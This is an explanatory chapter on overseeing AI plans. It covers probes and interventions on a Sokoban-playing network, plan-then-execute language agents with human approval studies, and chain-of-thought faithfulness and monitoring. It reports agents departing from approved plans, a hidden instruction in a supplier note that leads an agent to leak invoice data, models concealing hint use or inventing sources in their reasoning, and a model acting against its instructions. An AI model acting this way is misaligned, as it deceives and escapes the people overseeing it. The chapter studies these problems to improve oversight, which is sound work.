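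## Sokoban: finding a plan inside a neural network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The puzzles discussed here have an eight-by-eight playing area, four boxes and four targets.

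The developers of the Tug of War agent could display its search because they had written the search program. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Guez, Mirza and colleagues, introduced a Sokoban agent with no such program. The agent is a recurrent neural network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. Its designers gave it no description of what a push does or procedure for comparing sequences of moves. They chose a general design and relied on trial-and-error training to produce any planning the game might require.

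The network's memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network goes through three ticks, each of which updates all three layers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this design on 900,000 puzzles, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of puzzles it had not seen. They wanted to find out whether it was planning and whether they could read its plan before it moved.

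### Why good play is not enough

A network could solve many puzzles with rules of thumb, such as pushing each box towards the nearest free target unless a wall is in the way. With enough of these rules it might play like a planner, but it would contain no plan for an overseer to inspect.

This agent does better when it has time to wait, which looks more like planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that making a similar agent wait six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. But waiting might also help a network that relies on rules of thumb, for example if information needs several ticks to spread across the grid.

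Bush and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for a plan in the network's memory, watched how it developed, and changed it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed too.

### Reading the plan square by square

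The researchers first had to guess what form a plan would take. Because a push affects only neighbouring squares, they expected the network to store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose the last remaining box is in row 3, column 2, with the agent just to its left and the target in row 4, column 4. The agent pushes the box right twice, walks round it and pushes it down once.

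| Square | Agent will next step onto it | Agent will next push a box off it |
|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 2 | Moving right | Right |
| Row 3, column 3 | Moving right | Right |
| Row 2, column 3 | Moving up | Never |
| Row 2, column 4 | Moving right | Never |
| Row 3, column 4 | Moving down | Down |
| Row 4, column 4 (target) | Never | Never |

These values change during the game. After the first push, both entries for row 3, column 2 become "never". The values also depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each game before labelling the earlier positions.

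They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen concept from a network's internal activations. The simplest probe sees only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. If g is that list of numbers, the probe has a list of 32 weights w for each of the five values and calculates

score for "right" = w(right) · g

and so on for the others. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and picks the value with the highest score. With 160 weights and no view of the rest of the board, such a probe cannot work out a route for itself. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different puzzles. For comparison, they trained other probes on the contents of the board instead of the network's memory.

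Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "up" answers that are correct with the share of true "up" squares it finds. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the range of scores across the four directions for probes on the network's second layer.

| What the probe sees | Agent's next step | Next push of a box |
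|---|---|---|
| Memory for one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Board contents of one square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Memory for a block of nine squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Board contents of nine squares | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The network's memory contains information about future moves that a simple probe cannot get from the board. The probe's predictions improve only slightly when it also sees the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store most of its information about a square at that square.

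When the researchers drew an arrow for each predicted push, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. An observer could see which box the agent was going to push to which target, often early in the game. The maps contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. More of the mistakes were about the agent's walking than about the boxes, and later maps corrected nearly all of them.

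Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Even with access to a whole layer of memory, probes for "the action in three steps' time" and similar concepts did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan therefore seems to contain routes but not their timing. An overseer could learn from it where each box will go, but often not which box the agent will push first.

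### How the map changes while the agent waits

The maps develop over the first few ticks, with some routes growing forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, the map first showed a box taking a short route down a corridor to a nearby target. That route could not work, and the map then changed to a longer one. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. These are selected examples, many from puzzles the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they are weaker evidence than the probe scores.

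A more systematic test held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The maps' F1 scores rose over those ticks, meaning the maps more accurately predicted what the agent would eventually do.

Another test used puzzles with one box and one target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box and target at the entrance. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the puzzles without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed two steps of waiting to reach that level at ten squares and three at 14. The maps suggest that it used this time to extend its plan. At first they showed the agent making the push that seals the corridor. A path then grew back from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the planned push changed direction. A path that grows a few squares at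 a time would need more time for a longer corridor, while rules of thumb would not obviously need it.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step incurs a small penalty. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a game. On hard puzzles, the map of pushes had an F1 score of only 0.51 when a circle began, compared with 0.68 at the same point in games without circling. The map also improved about 60 per cent faster during the circles. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. An overseer who saw only the behaviour might think the agent was malfunctioning, but the map would show her that its plan was unfinished.

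### Why a readable plan may not be the agent's plan

A probe can find information that the network does not use. The hospital robot that learned to charge whenever it saw a warning board might also have a camera view of its battery gauge. A probe could then read the battery level accurately from the robot's network, even though the level had no effect on its decision to charge. A researcher could test whether the level had an effect by changing the network's internal record of it and seeing whether the robot still charged.

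Bush and colleagues did the equivalent in Sokoban, using the weights their probes had learned. To make the network represent "right" at a square, they added the probe's weights for "right" to the memory for that square:

new g = g + w(right)

They tested this on 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and on 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Without these changes, the agent took the short route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after the changes. As a control, they made changes of similar size using the weights of untrained probes.

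| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control changes, which used untrained probes, often worked too, though their success varied greatly from probe to probe. Disturbing the memory along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the other route. The evidence for a plan is therefore how much more often the changes worked with trained probes than with untrained ones. That margin is wide everywhere except for boxes at layer 1.

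In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the map also changed to fit the new route. This suggests that the network built a new plan around the altered squares rather than just making one forced move. Similar changes could improve its play. The agent never solved a set of corridor puzzles without waiting, but adding an arrow that led into the corridor allowed it to solve some immediately.

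### Information that is present but not used

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult puzzles. They altered the network's memory during ordinary play and checked whether the agent's action changed as intended. For their best-case figure, they tried each of the three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without immediately trapping a box.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
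|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push, by square | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step, by square | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box reads its concept fairly well, but changing what it reads hardly affects the agent. An overseer who saw only the F1 scores could not tell this probe from one that reads information the agent acts on.

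A similar gap appears between layers. Bush and colleagues trained another version of the network with nine layers and a single tick per move. Probes could read its planned pushes at layers six, seven and eight, and were slightly more accurate at eight than at six. But interventions on those pushes worked much better at layer six. The researchers suggest that the network changes its box plans at layer six and that later layers only store a record of them. If so, someone who chose a layer by probe accuracy could end up monitoring that record instead of the layer where the plans change.

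Interventions can also mislead. If the added weights are too large, they push the network into states that never occur in play, and its behaviour breaks down. Nor does a failed intervention prove that the network ignores the information. The low figures for the agent's own steps do not necessarily contradict the success rates above 90 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved by altering several squares, repeatedly, in puzzles with two clear alternatives. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, add that planned steps affect the agent only when it is not pushing a box, and that the test that produced the low figures did not separate those moments from the others.

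### The circuits that extend and cut paths

The 2025 paper does most of its analysis without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that many could be read directly. For example, one channel has a high value at a square if the agent is going to push a box right from there. They called 59 of the 96 *path channels* because these hold the future routes of the boxes and the agent.

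To check this classification, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

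Altering the path channels also changed the agent's actions more reliably than altering the memory with probes. The best-case success rate was 86.3 per cent for box movements, against 82.5 with a probe, and 53.2 per cent for the agent's movements, against 20.7. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan as well as to those that carried it. (Some other channels scored about 99 per cent, but these hold only the agent's next move.)

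The researchers could then examine the network's weights to see how it builds a route. Imagine a corridor of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The network raises the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target.
2. One set of weights copies a high value to the next square along, from 1 to 2. Another copies it backwards, from 5 to 4.
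3. The two segments meet at square 3, and the route is complete.
4. If there is a wall on square 4 instead, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend routes backwards now carry this value back through squares 3, 2 and 1 and cancel the route.

Other weights let a route turn a corner. They are weaker than the weights for going straight, so routes tend to turn only where necessary. If two routes lead away from a box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

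This mechanism helps answer whether the network considers several plans before choosing one, a question on which the earlier papers differed. Bush and colleagues saw signs of a search that evaluates several plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network generated several plans and picked the one with the highest value, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The circuits show that rival routes exist side by side and that one eliminates the other, but the network does not score and compare complete plans as the Tug of War agent does.

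The agent does not seem to compare route lengths either. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels contain no such penalty. Routes grow only a few squares per tick, so a shorter one usually connects the box to the target first, and the agent takes it for that reason. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. An overseer who believed that the agent compared lengths would not expect it to take the longer route when that route connects first.

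Because they understood the circuits, the researchers could also predict how changing them would affect the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. When the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network could solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. The main analysis covers one trained network, but the researchers found the same kinds of circuit in four others. They could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

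### Concepts chosen in advance

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for. Bush and colleagues' concepts worked well for Sokoban, but when they trained the same type of network on a small version of Pac-Man, the concept for the agent's next step onto a square failed. After some experimentation, they found that a concept limited to the next 16 steps worked better. The agent seemed to plan as far as a particular object, such as a pill, so even the new concept probably only correlated with its real plan. If they had stopped at the first concept, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. Reading channels by hand depends less on an initial guess, but someone still has to recognise a pattern in each one.

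Sokoban also makes the plan unusually easy to draw, because the network's memory has the same grid as the board and a plan consists of arrows on that grid. Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a different kind of network with no memory between moves, but that network also kept the layout of the board. Even the criteria for emergent planning listed in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) refer to boxes, targets and the memory cells of this particular design. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes interventions on plans in language models, but those plans are much simpler.

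Where there is no such grid, researchers may need a more powerful program to decode the plan, and that program could do some of the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this risk in a navigation task. If a decoder predicts one move at a time, its early predictions constrain the later ones, so it may produce a sensible route that was never in the agent's activations. The paper's decoder therefore predicts every move at once.

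### What an overseer could do with the map

An overseer would most want to use the map to stop the agent before it makes a push that leaves the puzzle unsolvable. That could be difficult, because the maps are least reliable at the start of a game, when such a push is already possible. If the agent moves before its map has settled, the map may show a plan that the agent is about to abandon. The overseer could make the agent wait for a few steps, which would improve both its play and the accuracy of the map.

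It is unknown whether people would oversee the agent better with the map. Bush and colleagues report no test with human overseers, and Taufeeque's group measured the network rather than people's oversight of it. A study could show people the opening of a game, with or without the map, and ask them to stop the agent if it was about to make the puzzle unsolvable. Some maps should contain wrong arrows, to test whether people rely on the maps too much.

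## Language-model agents that show a plan before acting

An agent built on a language model can write its plan in plain English before it acts, so an overseer can read the plan without the probes that researchers needed for the Sokoban agent. The overseer can also edit the plan before approving it. But the agent produces the plan and the actions separately, so the two may not match.

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a flight search or a payment service, through a program that runs the tool calls the model writes. In a *plan-then-execute* design, the model first writes a numbered list of steps, which the user can edit or accept. The model then writes a tool call for each step and receives the result before moving on to the next.

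### A trip to Japan

One of the tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is to plan a trip to Japan from 1 to 7 October. The user lists seven things to see, including the deer park at Nara on 4 October, and wants hotels for no more than 10,000 yen a night. The table compares a shortened version of the agent's plan with what the agent did when nobody intervened.

| Step in the plan | What the agent did |
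|---|---|
| Work out itineraries that fit the dates and sights, and show them all | Called the itinerary planner with the dates and sights |
| Ask the user to choose a route, and confirm it | Selected route 1 |
| Find and book hotels within 10,000 yen a night | Booked hotels for route 1 |

The researchers rated the plan as correct, but the agent should have selected route 2. It departed from the plan at the second step, where it chose a route without asking the user. The call that booked the hotels also included the route but no price limit. A user who had approved this plan could have caught the error only by noticing that the agent never asked about routes.

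### How people handled convincing plans

He and colleagues gave this task and five others to 248 people recruited online. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and worked in a simulation. One group had no control over the plan or the actions. A second could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. A third could correct or replace each action before it ran. A fourth could both edit the plan and change the actions. Nobody could change the plan once execution had begun.

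The researchers had rated three of the six initial plans as faulty. The trust figures in the table come from the group with no control.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, control of both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Faulty | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Faulty | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% | 52% |
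| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan the trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted the faulty plans 86 per cent of the time and the sound ones 87 per cent. The currency task shows why a fault could be hard to see. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one main step. This looks complete in English, but the agent made only one tool call per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but most people who could have split the step did not. Those who could intervene only during execution never got the right result, because they could not add the missing action.

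The agent sometimes got the right result from a faulty plan, so trusting such a plan was not always a mistake. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, but the agent still succeeded in most cases. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound but nearly always failed, and at least 57 per cent of the people with no control trusted a wrong result for that task.

Editing could also do harm. On a five-point scale, it lowered the average quality of the alarm plan from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the alarm task then had significantly fewer correct results. It raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4. Control over the actions helped significantly only with the trip, where correct results rose from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan.

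Involving people in either stage increased their mental load and lowered their confidence. The researchers had expected it to improve people's results and the match between their trust and the agent's reliability, but the data did not support any of the four hypotheses. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The three tasks with faulty plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Participants also had little to lose, since each correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence.

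### Magentic-UI

Unlike the agent in that study, Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI lets people change the plan throughout the task. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magentic-UI* that a coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, first asks about anything unclear and then writes the plan. Each step has a title, details and the name of the specialised agent that will do it, such as one that controls a web browser. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message before pressing "Accept Plan".

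The Orchestrator works from the same text that the user edited, so an edit changes the agent's instructions as well as the display. As it carries out the plan, it repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan no longer works, it writes a new one for the user to approve. The user can also pause the agent, take over its browser and then hand back control.

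An accepted plan still leaves most of the details open. On three of the four benchmarks that Microsoft used, the median plan had only two steps, and a step such as finding the latest papers on a subject can involve many clicks. Magentic-UI therefore has a second safeguard, the action guard. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval to upload a file but not to scroll. For a button click, which might be harmless or place an order, another language model decides whether approval is needed.

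Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, calculations and work with files. Working alone, the system answered 30.3 per cent correctly. It answered 51.9 per cent correctly with help from a simulated user, a second language model which had notes on how to solve each task. These notes included a plan written by a person, and the simulated user supplied an answer whenever the agent had none. The improvement therefore shows that well-informed help is valuable, but not whether a real overseer would notice a bad plan.

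Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once. They often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes. One noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website to look up ticket prices, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Half the participants thought the agent didn't need permission to put an item in a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before paying. One suggested a flow diagram to make the display less wordy.

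### Why a written plan guarantees less than a planner's output

A classical planner ensures that each action in the hospital robot's plan is possible in the state that the earlier actions produce, according to its planning model. A language model has no procedure that ensures this. It could write a plan that uses the lift even after reading that the lift is out of order, and the agent might not reject that step.

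The plans have become much better. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a separate validation program to check plans for 360 difficult problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner. GPT-3.5, from the same generation as the agent in the trip study, solved none. The newer models did worse when meaningless labels replaced the names in the problems, although Gemini remained competitive. These results contradict earlier claims that language models cannot plan reliably. However, the validator needed a formal planning model of each problem to catch invalid plans, and a request to plan a holiday does not come with one.

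Even a good plan can fail when the agent carries it out. Each action in a classical plan has a defined effect, whereas a language-model agent has to translate each sentence of its plan into a tool call. He and colleagues counted 717 cases in which the plan had the highest rating, and the result was wrong in 235 of them. In nearly half of these failures, the agent called the right tool with the wrong details, as it did with route 1. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

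Agents also skip or reorder steps. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models on web browsing, software repair and household tasks in a simulated world. Each agent wrote a plan and kept it in view, but was free to choose its next action. Depending on the model and benchmark, agents carried out every checkable step in the planned order in only 12 to 68 per cent of runs.

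Agents followed longer plans less often. On one web-browsing benchmark, the model Qwen3.6 kept to 59 per cent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 per cent of those with more than ten. Some decline is inevitable, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of following each step would complete a five-step plan as written 59 per cent of the time and a twelve-step plan 28 per cent of the time. The actual decline was much steeper, perhaps because the tasks with long plans were also harder.

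Departing from a plan can be the right decision, for example if a website is down. Plans still influence what agents do. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent whose instructions included a plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. An overseer may therefore do more harm by approving a poor plan than by letting the agent work without a plan.

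Developers can also build the order of the steps into the program that runs the agent. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. The best method for the household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising run, so some of that improvement probably came from the extra attempts.

### Checking the run against the plan

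The usual reply to these doubts is that people can check the plan against the record of the agent's actions. A plan is therefore easier to test than a chain of thought, which describes a computation that does not appear in that record.

Oota and colleagues used fixed rules to match each planned step to actions in the record, and a run passed if all the matches came in the right order. The trip to Japan would probably pass this check, because the agent planned itineraries, selected one and booked hotels in that order. To catch the error, the check would need a rule that the agent must ask the user a question before selecting a route. Another rule could compare the route with the date for Nara, and a third could compare each hotel's price with the limit. Someone has to write these rules, which together amount to a small planning model for the task.

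A language model can do the checking with less preparation. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for a model to find the plan in the record, score how well the agent followed it, and cite evidence for each deviation. In one example, a search agent gave its final answer without completing the investigation it had planned. Such a checker can handle plans nobody anticipated, but it can also misread the record.

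Neither kind of check will find a fault in the plan itself. The agent in the currency task could have followed every main step and still missed a transaction. A check may also miss harm the agent does between the planned steps, because the rules Oota and colleagues used allow any number of additional actions there. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a long-running model had acted against its instructions during internal use and that the company had paused access to it.

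### Approving actions one at a time

An overseer can guard against unplanned actions by approving each action before it runs, but an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), approving actions properly also requires keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions, and current displays do little to help with this.

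Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest set of figures, on the company's programming agent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. People evidently engage more with plans, but the higher rejection rate does not show that they catch faulty ones, because they may be rejecting sound plans that are not what they want.

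Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session is still strong evidence of fatigue.

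Users seem to change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user can tell that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects, in some cases because they ran only general checks.

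In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had more encouraging results with approval screens. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so only the earlier steps show that the request breaks the user's rule.

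Eighty volunteers, divided among four versions of the screen, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With the user's rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
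| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen stated that the attachment contained material from the raw rows, linked to the relevant steps, and left the participant to decide whether this broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

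Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see, and each person judged only 12. The experiment therefore could not show whether the better screens would still help after 50 harmless requests. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the stated consequence.

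## Language models: the reasoning they write and the computation traced inside them

An overseer who approves a language-model agent's plan may not know why the model proposed it. When the agent planning the trip to Japan selected route 1, it might have checked both routes against the date for Nara or just taken the first route on the list. The overseer could look for the reason in the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. She could also ask someone to trace the computation inside the network, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic have done for short pieces of text.

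The way a language model produces text affects whether its written reasoning or its internal computation is more likely to contain the reason for an output. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through all its layers once, then adds the token to the text and starts again. A simple inference can happen within a single pass and leave no trace in the text. A long calculation usually doesn't fit in one pass, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back on later passes.

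### Planting a hint

Researchers often treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

The usual way to test this assumption is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, so a faithful account should mention the hint. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* traces the approach to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who compared sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to newer models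 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava count it among several papers that rely heavily on whether the model mentions the hint.

The results depend on the hint. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Claude's chains of thought counted as faithful 60 per cent of the time when the hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, but never when it looked like part of the program that would grade the answer. METR also found that small changes in a hint's presentation could alter the results.

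*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a long chain of thought before a separate answer. It collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The last figure in the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
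| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both | 32.3% |

An overseer who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88 per cent if she had also read the chain of thought. For some combinations of model and hint, more than nine in ten answers left out a hint that the chain of thought had mentioned. A product that shows users only the answer therefore hides much of the available evidence.

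### What a missing hint proves

A model that doesn't mention a hint may not have used it. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the correct answers, a researcher could have mistaken these lucky guesses for concealed use of the hints.

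Zaman and Srivastava object more generally that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false, because a network carries out many calculations in parallel and a few paragraphs of text cannot include them all. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test, many passed, including more than half in some models. The hint test alone therefore cannot establish how faithful a model's reasoning is. Even so, an incomplete chain of thought may omit the fact an overseer needs. An account of the hospital robot, for example, could mention the battery and leave out the warning board.

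Models also give misleading accounts when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions containing plainly illogical steps that the model had not acknowledged. Human checkers confirmed 13 such solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When asked in a separate session to look for illogical steps, the same model found one in each of the 13, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. An overseer could use a second reading by the same model to choose which solutions to check, but would still have to check them.

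### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR responds to the hint experiments by arguing that people should think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model that reads "the answer is A" can use that hint without writing anything. If using the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model will probably need the scratchpad, and an overseer can read what it writes there.

To test this, METR gave models hard maths problems along with clues of varying difficulty. It kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. In one clue, a note in a program's history gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. The sentence has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To check whether a model needed to write out its reasoning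 to solve a clue, METR asked it to give the clue's answer immediately.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write out its steps to use the clue. It found only three in which the model might have both left out its steps and failed to mention the clue. METR counts reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if all the steps are there, even if the model gives a false source for them. In one of its examples, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model claims that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The hint experiments used a stricter standard, which requires a model to admit that it used a clue. By that standard, the models METR tested were not reliably faithful even when the clue was complex.

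An overseer may not need a model to admit using a clue if she can see that something is wrong. METR gave another language model the maths problem and the solver's chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It caught about 99 per cent even when the clue was so easy that the solver didn't need to write about it, perhaps because an answer that doesn't follow from the work looks suspicious.

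These rates would still produce many false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose one run in 100 uses a forbidden clue. In 10,000 runs, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 that used one and wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900. About one flag in five would be correct, and a person checking them would face the same fatigue as the users who approved an agent's actions one at a time.

The experiment was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR had to strongly instruct the models to use them, which may have led them to write about the clues more. The runs with clues also used different prompts from those without, which may have made the detector's task easier than a real monitor's. METR expects chains of thought to reveal complex misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, much better than simple misbehaviour. For example, a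 model that screens job applications could take an applicant's sex or race into account within a single pass and never write about it.

A monitor may find less in the reasoning that later models write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Building a graph of the calculation

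Anthropic's researchers trace a model's computation without relying on what the model writes about itself. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so labeling the neurons is not enough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for part of the network.

The substitute consists of *features*, which play the same role as neurons but are active much less often. Training rewards it for reproducing the output of the original neurons while using as few features as possible. On a given token, about a hundred features are active. Researchers label a feature by looking at pieces of text that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of Texas would get the label "Texas".

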